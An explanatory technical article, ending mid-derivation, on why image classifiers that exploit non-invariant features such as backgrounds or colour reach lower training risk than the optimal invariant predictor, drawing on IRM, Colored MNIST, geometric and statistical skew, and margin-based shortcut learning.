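# Why a classifier that uses non-invariant features can have lower training risk than the invariant predictor, and why it then fails on shifted data

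## What is an invariant predictor, and what is it meant to achieve?

Developers usually train an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, by minimizing its error on a set of labelled examples. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and most of the photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert. A neural network can reach a low error by labelling green backgrounds "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this thought experiment to introduce the problem, and many later papers repeat it.

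The example of the cow on the beach is based on real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two photographs of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among its top five labels. They also trained a classifier on wildlife pictures from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those ten places and 41.04% of pictures from nine places it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the error to 8.14% for the familiar places and 19.56% for the new ones. The error for new places was still more than double, so the background alone may not explain the gap.

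Grass helps a classifier label the pictures already collected, so a classifier that ignores the background may make more mistakes in every place those pictures come from. It may still be the better choice for a new country. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes the general point that a model of the true process behind the data could have a higher training error than a model of spurious correlations.

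Colored MNIST is a synthetic task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is below five, but the experimenters flip it a quarter of the time, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. An ordinarily trained network reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test set. (Colour alone gives 85% on the pooled training data, so the network presumably memorised some images as well.) The best possible rule that ignores colour scores 75% on both, so choosing between the two by training accuracy would favour the network that fails on the test set.

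### Environments, risk and features

An *environment* is one of several data sources, such as a country, a hospital, a camera or a year, each with its own joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In the cow example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures in the first environment show pasture, against 90% in the second. Cows and grass are strongly linked in both, and the difference between 80% and 90% is the only sign in the data that the link is not a fixed property of cows. The common practice of shuffling data from different sources removes that sign. The makers of MNIST, the digit collection behind the coloured version, shuffled digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. Keeping the sources separate is not always enough, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a spurious feature can look invariant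 when the environments do not vary the right factors.

The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\,].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad a single prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$ for labels $y=\pm1$, also depends on confidence and grows large for confident mistakes. The square loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. *Empirical risk* is the average loss on a sample, and *empirical risk minimization* (ERM) chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss over all the training data. Theoretical papers often assume an unlimited sample from each environment, to rule out too little data as the cause of a failure.

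ERM aims at a good average over the environments observed. The goal of invariant prediction is a low *worst-case risk*, the highest risk over all environments considered possible:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution". The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is larger than the set of training environments, and someone has to say what belongs in it. If the relation between an animal's shape and its name could also change at random, no predictor would be safe.

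A predictor can be split into a *featurizer* $\Phi$, which turns the raw input, such as pixels, into a list of features, and a final classifier $\beta$, which turns those features into a prediction. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment, as the animal's shape does in the cow example. The relation between a *non-invariant feature*, such as the background, and the label can change from one environment to another.

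Much of the literature calls non-invariant features "spurious". *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that in statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. The paper surveyed machine-learning work on the subject and found that very few papers relied on a causal definition. Whether a correlation is stable is a separate question from whether it is causal. For example, the moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tide and moonlight is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and a forecaster could use it.

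*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word "spurious" because the label causes the features in its model, much as a disease causes its symptoms. A correlation between a cause and its effect is not spurious, no matter how much its strength varies between clinics.

### A model with two kinds of features

The model of Rosenfeld and colleagues is simple enough to solve by hand. In every environment the label $y$ is $+1$ with the same probability $\eta$, and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, the invariant features $z_c$ and the non-invariant features $z_e$ follow separate normal distributions:

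$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Each kind of feature thus forms two round clouds of points, one per label, centred on opposite sides of zero. The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The subscript $e$ means "environmental" and also indexes the environment. If $z_e$ describes the scenery, a long vector $\mu_e$ means that the scenery predicts the label well, and $\mu_e = 0$ means that it doesn't help predict the label. Changing the sign of $\mu_e$ puts the cows on sand and the camels on grass.

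The classifier receives the features only through an observation $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the two groups without losing information, as a camera mixes animal and scenery into pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues write $d_c$ and $d_e$ for the numbers of invariant and non-invariant features and $E$ for the number of training environments. They expect $E < d_c \ll d_e$ for complex data such as images.

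The best use of $z_c$ alone follows from Bayes' rule. The log-odds of the label (the logarithm of the probability of $+1$ over the probability of $-1$) are

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z_c)}{P(y=-1\mid z_c)} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{\|z_c+\mu_c\|^2-\|z_c-\mu_c\|^2}{2\sigma_c^2} = \beta_0 + \beta_c^{\top} z_c,$$

with $\beta_0 = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ and $\beta_c = 2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$. The squared terms cancel and leave a linear rule. With one feature, $\mu_c = \sigma_c = 1$ and balanced labels, the coefficient is 2, and an observation of $z_c = 0.5$ gives log-odds of 1, or a probability of about 73% for the label $+1$.

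Rosenfeld and colleagues define the *optimal invariant predictor* as the featurizer that recovers exactly $z_c$, together with these coefficients. It has to use all the invariant features, because a featurizer that outputs nothing also behaves identically in every environment but is useless.

The optimal invariant predictor differs from the *Bayes classifier*, which has the lowest possible risk in a given environment because it uses everything informative there. Since $z_c$ and $z_e$ are independent once the label is fixed, the Bayes classifier adds one more term to the log-odds:

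$$\beta_0 + \frac{2\mu_c^{\top} z_c}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{2\mu_e^{\top} z_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

The optimal invariant predictor leaves out the last term because that term changes with the environment. So "optimal" here does not mean the lowest risk on the training data.

The optimal invariant predictor is meant to achieve the lowest worst-case risk across environments. Its output depends only on $z_c$, whose joint distribution with the label never changes, so its risk is the same in every environment. In an environment where $\mu_e = 0$, the non-invariant features are pure noise, so the extra term vanishes and the optimal invariant predictor is the Bayes classifier. No other predictor can have a lower risk in that environment, and therefore none can have a lower worst-case risk. This argument assumes that the possible environments include one where the non-invariant features carry no information.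 If cows were certain to stand mostly on grass in every environment, there would be no reason to ignore the grass when classifying them.

### From causal prediction to Invariant Risk Minimization

*Invariant Causal Prediction* (ICP) brought the idea of using several environments to find stable relations into this literature. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015 preprint, 2016 journal article). ICP builds on the fact that the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same if an experimenter changes other variables but leaves the mechanism behind $Y$ alone.

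Their method uses this fact to search for the causes. For every subset of the measured variables, it tests whether a single regression, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors, fits all the environments. It then keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With a test at level $\alpha$, the kept variables are all true causal predictors with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The method identifies no causes from a single environment, and further environments can only lengthen the list of causes that the data identify. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues state that a predictor built on the direct causes minimises the worst-case risk, and that any predictor that uses another variable fails under some intervention.

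ICP does not work on photographs. The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ of them. The more serious problem is that pixels are the wrong variables to choose from. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that when every observed variable mixes causal and non-causal quantities, no subset of the observed variables isolates the causal ones.

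Arjovsky and colleagues therefore searched over featurizers instead of subsets. A small regression example illustrates their goal. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.909 in the first environment and 0.952 in the second. This small difference shows that $X_2$ is non-invariant. ERM still uses $X_2$, because adding it cuts the expected square loss in the first environment from 10 to 0.91. But if a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million, the regression that uses it makes very large errors.

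*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) turns the discrepancy into a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R^e(\beta\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta \in \arg\min_{\bar\beta} R^e(\bar\beta\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training environments and $\beta\circ\Phi$ means "apply $\Phi$, then $\beta$". The goal is to find features and one final classifier with the lowest average risk, on the condition that no other final classifier on the same features has lower risk in any single environment. A pair that meets this condition is *feasible*. For the square and logistic losses, and with no restriction on the form of the final classifier, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove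 that a pair is feasible exactly when inputs with the same feature value have the same average label in every environment where that value occurs.

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that camels are as closely tied to sand as cows are to pasture. A featurizer that encodes only the background violates the invariance constraint, because a green background indicates a cow with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, and no single probability is right for both. A featurizer that encodes the animal's shape satisfies the constraint. So does one that encodes nothing, when the labels are balanced, but it predicts badly, and the other part of the objective, minimising the average risk, rules it out. The remaining predictor should use all the invariant features and nothing else. Under the 0-1 loss, however, "green means cow" is the best background-based rule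 in both environments, so the background featurizer would satisfy the constraint.

The constraint is hard to compute with, since checking a single featurizer means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They first considered the distance between the shared final classifier and the best one for each environment, but in the regression example that distance jumps at exactly the featurizer they wanted to find. They settled on the gradient of the risk, which is zero at an optimum and varies smoothly around it. They also noticed that a featurizer can absorb any rescaling of the final classifier, so they fixed the latter at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. The result is *IRMv1*:

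$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big[\, R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The penalty measures how much each environment's risk would change if one multiplied all predictions by a number $w$ slightly different from 1. With a convex loss, it is zero exactly when no rescaling would lower the risk in any environment. For the square loss this means $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)(\Phi(X^e)-Y^e)]=0$, which is one equation per environment regardless of the number of features. When the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 0, the objective is ERM, and a large $\lambda$ pushes the solution towards satisfying the equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a similar objective that keeps $\beta$ and penalises the gradient with respect to all its coefficients.

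IRM is still the usual point of reference for invariant prediction with neural networks. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) calls it the seminal framework connecting the two, but notes that it often fails to recover the true invariant predictor even in linear settings. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant predictors could keep both the risk term and the penalty low, and Rosenfeld and colleagues later proved that some can.

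## Why does using non-invariant features lower the training risk?

A classifier can ignore extra features, so the lowest risk it can achieve with both the animal and the background is never higher than the lowest risk it can achieve with the animal alone. This holds for any loss and any number of environments. Adding the background can reduce the lowest achievable risk if the background carries information about the label that the animal does not.

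How much this explains depends on the task. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape indicates the wrong label for a quarter of the images, and colour provides some of the missing information about the label. Even perfect training on unlimited data would therefore produce a classifier that uses colour. In a clear photograph of a cow, the animal alone determines the label, so the background adds no information. Trained networks still use the background because of the training algorithm and the finite sample.

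### The gain equals the missing information

Suppose that every training environment contributes an equal share of the data, and let $p$ be the pooled joint distribution of the label $Y$, the invariant features $Z_c$ and the non-invariant features $Z_e$. The classifier does not receive the name of the environment as an input. It outputs a probability $q(y\mid z)$ for each label, and its log loss on an example is $-\log q$ of the true label. (The logistic loss is the same quantity, with $f(x)$ read as the log-odds.) For any set of features $Z$, the risk splits into two parts:

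$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid Z)] = H(Y\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\big].$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about the label once $Z$ is known. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. Training can change only the KL term, so the lowest possible risk is $H(Y\mid Z)$.

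With $Z_c$ alone, the best classifier is the optimal invariant predictor, because $p(y\mid z_c)$ is the same in every environment and so also in the pool. Its risk is $H(Y\mid Z_c)$. With both kinds of feature the lowest risk is $H(Y\mid Z_c,Z_e)$, and the difference is the *conditional mutual information*:

$$H(Y\mid Z_c)-H(Y\mid Z_c,Z_e)=I(Y;Z_e\mid Z_c)\ \ge\ 0.$$

It is zero only if, among examples with the same invariant features, the non-invariant features are unrelated to the label in the pooled data.

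Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out the converse, that any predictor with a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor must use non-invariant features, because processing $Z_c$ cannot add information to it. A classifier with an expected accuracy above 75% in the Colored MNIST training environments must therefore use colour.

The gain can be large even if each non-invariant feature is weak. In the normal model of the previous section, with balanced labels, the Bayes classifier for an environment has the error rate

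$$F\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{\|\mu_c\|^2}{\sigma_c^2}+\frac{\|\mu_e\|^2}{\sigma_e^2}}\,\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With one invariant feature and $\mu_c=\sigma_c=1$, the optimal invariant predictor makes $F(-1)$, or 15.9%, errors. Now add 100 non-invariant features, each with mean 0.2 and variance 1. A classifier that used just one of them would be wrong 42% of the time. Together they add $100\times0.2^2=4$ under the root, and the error falls to $F(-\sqrt5)$, about 1.3%. Images plausibly have many more non-invariant features than invariant ones, so this case matters in practice.

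### When the gain is strictly positive

Rosenfeld and colleagues show in an appendix lemma that, under certain conditions, a classifier that leaves out any feature has a strictly higher logistic risk than the Bayes classifier. The lemma assumes that the label follows a logistic regression on the features $z$, so the probability of $y=1$ is $\sigma(\beta^\top z)$ with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. It also requires that no group of features makes a combined contribution to $\beta^\top z$ that is always zero, and that no feature is a linear combination of the others. These requirements exclude features with no bearing on the label and features that repeat others, such as the same length in metres and in feet.

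The Bayes classifier has the lowest expected loss at every observation, so any other classifier has a higher expected loss wherever its output differs. Dropping a nonzero term changes the output, and the conditions guarantee that the term is nonzero with positive probability.

The 0-1 loss depends only on which label is more probable, so the lemma needs one more condition for this loss. With positive probability, the omitted term must have the opposite sign from the remaining terms and a greater magnitude. Otherwise the extra features change the classifier's confidence but never its decision. In an example from Lopez-Paz, lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the log loss only from 0.67 to 0.71 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), but raises the 0-1 loss from 0 to 1.

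In the normal model, any environment with $\mu_e\neq0$ meets the extra condition. Normal variables have no upper limit, so some pictures will always show an ambiguous animal on a very typical background, and for those pictures the background determines the predicted label.

### Colored MNIST with two bits

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, which makes every quantity easy to calculate. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ still has an error rate of 25%. The colour bit $X_2$ still has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments, or 15% when they are pooled. Given the label, the errors in the two bits are independent.

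Suppose that both bits are $+1$. The label $+1$ then has weight $0.75\times0.85=0.6375$ and the label $-1$ has weight $0.25\times0.15=0.0375$. The average label is

$$\frac{0.6375-0.0375}{0.6375+0.0375}=0.889.$$

If the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$, the weights are $0.75\times0.15=0.1125$ and $0.25\times0.85=0.2125$, and the average label is $-0.308$. Under the square loss the best prediction is the average label, so ERM finds this table:

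| | Colour $+1$ | Colour $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Digit $+1$ | 0.889 | −0.308 |
| Digit $-1$ | 0.308 | −0.889 |

Colour contributes log-odds of $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.73$ and the digit only $\log 3=1.10$, so the digit can weaken the prediction, but its sign always follows the colour. The optimal invariant predictor outputs $0.5$ or $-0.5$, depending only on the digit.

| Loss | ERM, colour 10% wrong | ERM, colour 20% wrong | Optimal invariant predictor, either environment |
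|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Square, halved | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.375 |
| Log, in nats | 0.286 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

The table multiplies the square loss by one half, as Kamath and colleagues do, and its log-loss row uses the probabilities that correspond to the same average labels. ERM has the lower risk in both environments under all three losses. Its average log loss is 0.354 nats, which is 0.208 nats below that of the optimal invariant predictor, and this difference is exactly $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)$. Because ERM has the lower risk in both environments, choosing the predictor by its worst training environment instead of the average would still select ERM. Using colour makes the predictor worse than the invariant one only when the colour's relation to the label changes.

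The experimenters choose the colour after they flip a quarter of the labels, so the colour carries information about which labels they flipped, and the digit does not. If they had matched the colour to the original label instead, colour would add nothing to the digit, and using it would not lower the training risk despite the same amount of label noise. When labels are noisy, non-invariant features therefore give an advantage only if they are related to the noise, which could happen if annotators guessed the species in blurry pictures from the background.

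Kamath and colleagues also consider a task in which the digit is wrong 10% of the time, and the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. ERM outputs 0.938 when both bits are $+1$ and 0.446 when the digit is $+1$ and the colour is $-1$. The optimal invariant predictor outputs 0.8 in both cases. The two predictors make the same decision on every input, so both have an error rate of 10%. ERM still has a lower halved square loss, at 0.15 and 0.16 in the two environments against 0.18 in both for the invariant predictor, because colour indicates how confident a prediction should be. The extra condition for the 0-1 loss excludes this situation.

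### Correlations that cancel across environments

The reduction in training risk from using colour depends on the pooled relation between colour and label, so it can vanish even if colour is highly informative in each environment. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in another of equal size. In the pooled data, colour agrees with the label half the time, $I(Y;X_2\mid X_1)$ is zero, and ERM outputs $\pm0.5$, as the optimal invariant predictor does.

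Partial cancellation is more likely in practice. Adding one environment with 10% agreement to the original two brings the average agreement to 60%. The digit then predicts the label better than colour does, so using colour no longer lowers the 0-1 risk, but it still lowers the log loss by about 0.015 nats. Adding a further environment with 20% agreement removes that gain too. The balance also depends on how much data each environment supplies, so colour becomes useful again if most of the pictures come from the environments with 80% and 90% agreement.

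In the regression example of the previous section, the coefficient on the effect $X_2$ is positive in every environment, so combining environments never cancels it. Lopez-Paz uses this example to argue that minimising training error over any combination of environments makes the predictor use spurious inputs. This holds for the regression, where the relation changes only in strength, but the two-bit case shows that it does not hold when the sign can change.

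### When the invariant features already determine the label

If the invariant features determine the label, $H(Y\mid Z_c)$ is zero and no other feature can reduce it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that the information argument weakens as the invariant feature becomes less noisy in a two-feature version of the normal model. The Bayes classifier has to use both features while the invariant feature is noisy, but it approaches a rule that uses the invariant feature alone as the noise goes to zero.

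Yet networks still use non-invariant features when they don't need them to predict the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested this on two image datasets where they assume the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the hair is blond, and the non-invariant feature is gender. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird, and the non-invariant feature is the background, which is land or water. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and non-invariant feature where the classifier does worst. Ordinary training reached 72.8% on CelebA and 70.8% on Waterbirds.

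Using non-invariant features can lower the training risk partly because of the log loss. A classifier can reach zero 0-1 risk with finite weights, but its log loss keeps falling as its confidence grows. Lopez-Paz notes that training therefore keeps inflating the outputs after the classifier gets every training example right. When the size of the weights is limited, a non-invariant feature can still lower the loss by making many predictions more confident.

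For a linear classifier $f(x)=w^\top x$, the *margin* of an example is $y f(x)$, which is positive if the prediction is correct and grows with its confidence. If a linear rule can separate the training data, many classifiers may have zero training error, and gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the direction of the *max-margin classifier*, the shortest vector $w$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The max-margin classifier uses the background if doing so allows a shorter $w$ to meet this margin requirement.

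### Geometric skew

The background can correlate with the label in the training data and still not be worth using in this sense. Nagarajan and colleagues begin with a dataset of four distinct points in which the invariant feature equals the label and the background feature is $+B$ or $-B$, agreeing with the label in most examples but not all. A classifier with weights $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ has a margin of $w_{\mathrm{inv}}+Bw_{\mathrm{sp}}$ on the examples where the background agrees with the label and $w_{\mathrm{inv}}-Bw_{\mathrm{sp}}$ on the rest. Any weight on the background lowers one of these margins, so $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ has to grow to compensate. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the background no weight, even if the background matches the label in 99% of the examples.

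Real data differ from the four points because animals vary. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how long the weights must be to separate MNIST and CIFAR-10 images (small pictures of ten kinds of objects) and found that the length grows with the number of images. They suspect this is because a larger sample contains more of the rare, hard cases. If so, the many cows on grass include harder cases than the few cows on sand, and classifying them by invariant features alone takes longer weights. They call this difference in length a *geometric skew*. A classifier can avoid the longer weights by using the background to help with the majority, and it then needs only short weights on the invariant features to handle the minority.

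Suppose the hardest majority example with label $+1$ has an invariant feature of 1 and a background of $+1$, while the hardest minority example with that label has an invariant feature of 3 and a background of $-1$. The examples for $-1$ are mirror images. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature needs a weight of 1 to give both examples a margin of at least 1. The weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$ on the invariant feature and the background also achieve this, since $0.5+0.5=1$ and $1.5-0.5=1$, and their norm is only about 0.71. The max-margin classifier minimizes this norm, so it gives the background as much weight as the invariant feature. It would give an animal with an invariant feature of 1 on the unusual background a score of 0.

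Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into bounds. Let $r$ be the length of the weights needed to separate the minority with invariant features alone, divided by the length needed for the whole dataset. For a background feature of $\pm1$, the informal version of their theorem is

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\mathrm{sp}}\ \le\ \frac1r-1.$$

If $r=0.04$, the weight on the background is at least 0.6. When the minority is as hard to separate as the whole dataset, $r=1$ and the upper bound on this weight is zero. A stronger correlation leaves fewer minority examples, which lowers $r$ and raises the lower bound.

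The theorem covers linear classifiers, and the evidence for networks comes from experiments. In one, Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images and matched the colour to the class in half of them. The accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, fell by at least 10 percentage points when the correlation changed. In another, they gave about 20 of 18,000 cat and dog pictures a greenish tint and the rest a bluish one, independently of the label. Accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points on an all-green test set. They attribute this to a less visible correlation between the label and a particular combination of differences between the blue and green channels. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish.

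### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also rely on the background in data where the max-margin classifier ignores it. The four-point dataset is such a case. Take $B=1$ and let the background match the label with probability $p$. To simplify the calculation, replace the logistic loss by the similar exponential loss $e^{-yf(x)}$ and let the weights follow the gradient continuously from zero. The margins on the majority and the minority then grow separately:

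$$w_{\mathrm{inv}}+w_{\mathrm{sp}}=\log(2pt+1),\qquad w_{\mathrm{inv}}-w_{\mathrm{sp}}=\log(2(1-p)t+1).$$

For $p=0.9$ the weights develop as follows:

| Training time $t$ | $w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ | $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$ | Ratio $w_{\mathrm{sp}}/w_{\mathrm{inv}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The weight on the background rises towards $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and stays there while the invariant weight slowly outgrows it. Halving the ratio of the background weight to the invariant weight takes a thousand times as much training. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew* and prove that, for a broader class of tasks, the ratio falls in proportion to $1/\log t$, with a factor that increases with the correlation. The classifier comes to rely on the background early in training, because all examples start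 with about the same loss and so the majority dominates the gradient. By the time the minority's larger losses matter, the gradients have become small.

They isolated the effect by duplicating examples. They made two copies of a set of images, adding a feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then repeated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an example does not change the max-margin classifier, so any difference must come from how training proceeds. Networks trained on the skewed data relied more on the added feature, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

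It is less clear how much harm this does. In the table, the invariant weight is always larger than the background weight, so the classifier labels all four kinds of point correctly even if the correlation reverses. The remaining weight on the background causes errors only when the animal is hard to recognise or the background feature is stronger than in training.

### Margins and memorised exceptions

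Puli and colleagues make a similar objection to the theorem on geometric skew. They give an example of a classifier that puts positive weight on the non-invariant feature and still has 100% test accuracy, so a positive weight does not imply errors. They therefore looked for conditions under which the max-margin classifier fails badly.

Their task has 300 inputs. One equals the label exactly. Another is a non-invariant feature, which they call a *shortcut*. It is ten times as large as the first and matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes over the training set. The training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so training had not stalled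 at a high loss.

The model was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut matches the label, and on about 30% of the exceptions. It had fitted the exceptions in the training data through their noise, which doesn't help with new ones. Using the shortcut and fitting the exceptions this way requires only a short weight vector. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the invariant feature, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the invariant feature. To correct an exception, the model can add a little of that example's own noise pattern to the weights. The benefit to the exception grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs $d$, while the disturbance to other examples grows only like $\sqrt d$.

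Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the invariant feature if the sample is large, exceptions make up less than a tenth of it, the noise inputs sufficiently outnumber the exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. Under these conditions, the classifier does worse than chance on new exceptions. The result also covers models with fewer weights than training examples.

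The mechanism requires noise inputs because the model uses them to memorise. It also depends on the size of the shortcut, which is an assumption about how prominent a background is in the input. The theorem therefore shows what can happen, but not how often photographs meet its conditions.

Changing the loss while keeping the data gives better evidence. If every training example must have the same margin and there are more examples than input dimensions, the only linear solution in this task puts all the weight on the invariant feature. Puli and colleagues therefore tried losses that discourage margins above a certain size, such as the logistic loss plus a multiple of $f(x)^2$. On their synthetic task, a neural network had worse-than-chance test accuracy with the ordinary loss and 100% with the modified ones. With the $f(x)^2$ penalty, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds,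 from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. These are averages of only two runs, and the CelebA result with the ordinary loss had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The networks were also large enough to have many solutions with equal margins, so the proof for the linear task does not apply to them.

### Simplify and memorise

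In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz quotes a more general hypothesis from his 2026 book, that systems that minimise training error "quickly learn a simplistic pattern" that covers most examples and then memorise the ones that contradict it. In the cow example, a network would first learn the background rule and then memorise the labels of the few cows on beige backgrounds. It would make no training errors but would still fail on every new cow on a beach.

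The essay supports this with a thought experiment, but the linear model of Puli and colleagues does behave this way. They dispute one common explanation. Research on *simplicity bias* has found that networks learn simple functions, such as linear ones, before more complicated ones. In their task the shortcut and the invariant feature are both linear, so simplicity in this sense cannot explain why the model relies on the shortcut. They also argue that a bias in early training does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. One possible explanation is the slow decay under statistical skew. Another is that little training loss is left to reduce once the network has memorised the exceptions.

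Lopez-Paz's earlier point that a model of the true process could have higher training error holds for noisy tasks such as Colored MNIST. It does not hold when the invariant features determine the label, because a model of the true process then makes no errors, and a model that uses non-invariant features can at best match it.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Changing the optimiser's settings can separate the two explanations, because it leaves the data and the information in them unchanged. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under the ordinary loss varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero). Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found the same tendency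 across many architectures and datasets. Most of their tasks have fully informative invariant features. In one task, each picture contains two digits. The left digit determines the label, and the right digit matches the label 97.5% of the time. Networks trained with large learning rates relied less on the right digit. Barsbey and colleagues trace this to confident mistakes during training on examples where the shortcut fails, which suggests that large steps keep the network from settling on the shortcut.

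Based on the group accuracies in the linear experiment, the model should correctly classify about $0.9\times90\%+0.1\times30\%=84\%$ of new examples from the training distribution, while the invariant feature alone gives 100%. The shortcut therefore tied with the invariant feature on the training sample but had no advantage in risk. A developer who compared the two classifiers on held-out data would choose the invariant one. In Colored MNIST, the same comparison favours colour, and collecting more pictures from the same two environments would only make that result more certain.

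## What happens to this classifier when the data shift?

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST and then leaves it unchanged. In the test environment the digit bit is still wrong 25% of the time, and the errors in the two bits are still independent given the label. Only the colour changes, and it now disagrees with the label in a fraction $\beta$ of the pictures. Let $A$ be the classifier's average loss on pictures whose colour agrees with the label, and $B$ its average loss on the others. Its risk is

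$$R(\beta) = (1-\beta)A + \beta B = A + (B-A)\,\beta.$$

Neither $A$ nor $B$ depends on $\beta$, so the risk is a straight line in $\beta$ with slope $B-A$. This holds for any fixed classifier and any loss.

The decision of the ERM rule always follows the colour. Under the 0-1 loss this means $A=0$ and $B=1$, so its error rate is simply $\beta$. For the halved square loss, inserting ERM's outputs from the previous section for a picture with label $+1$ gives

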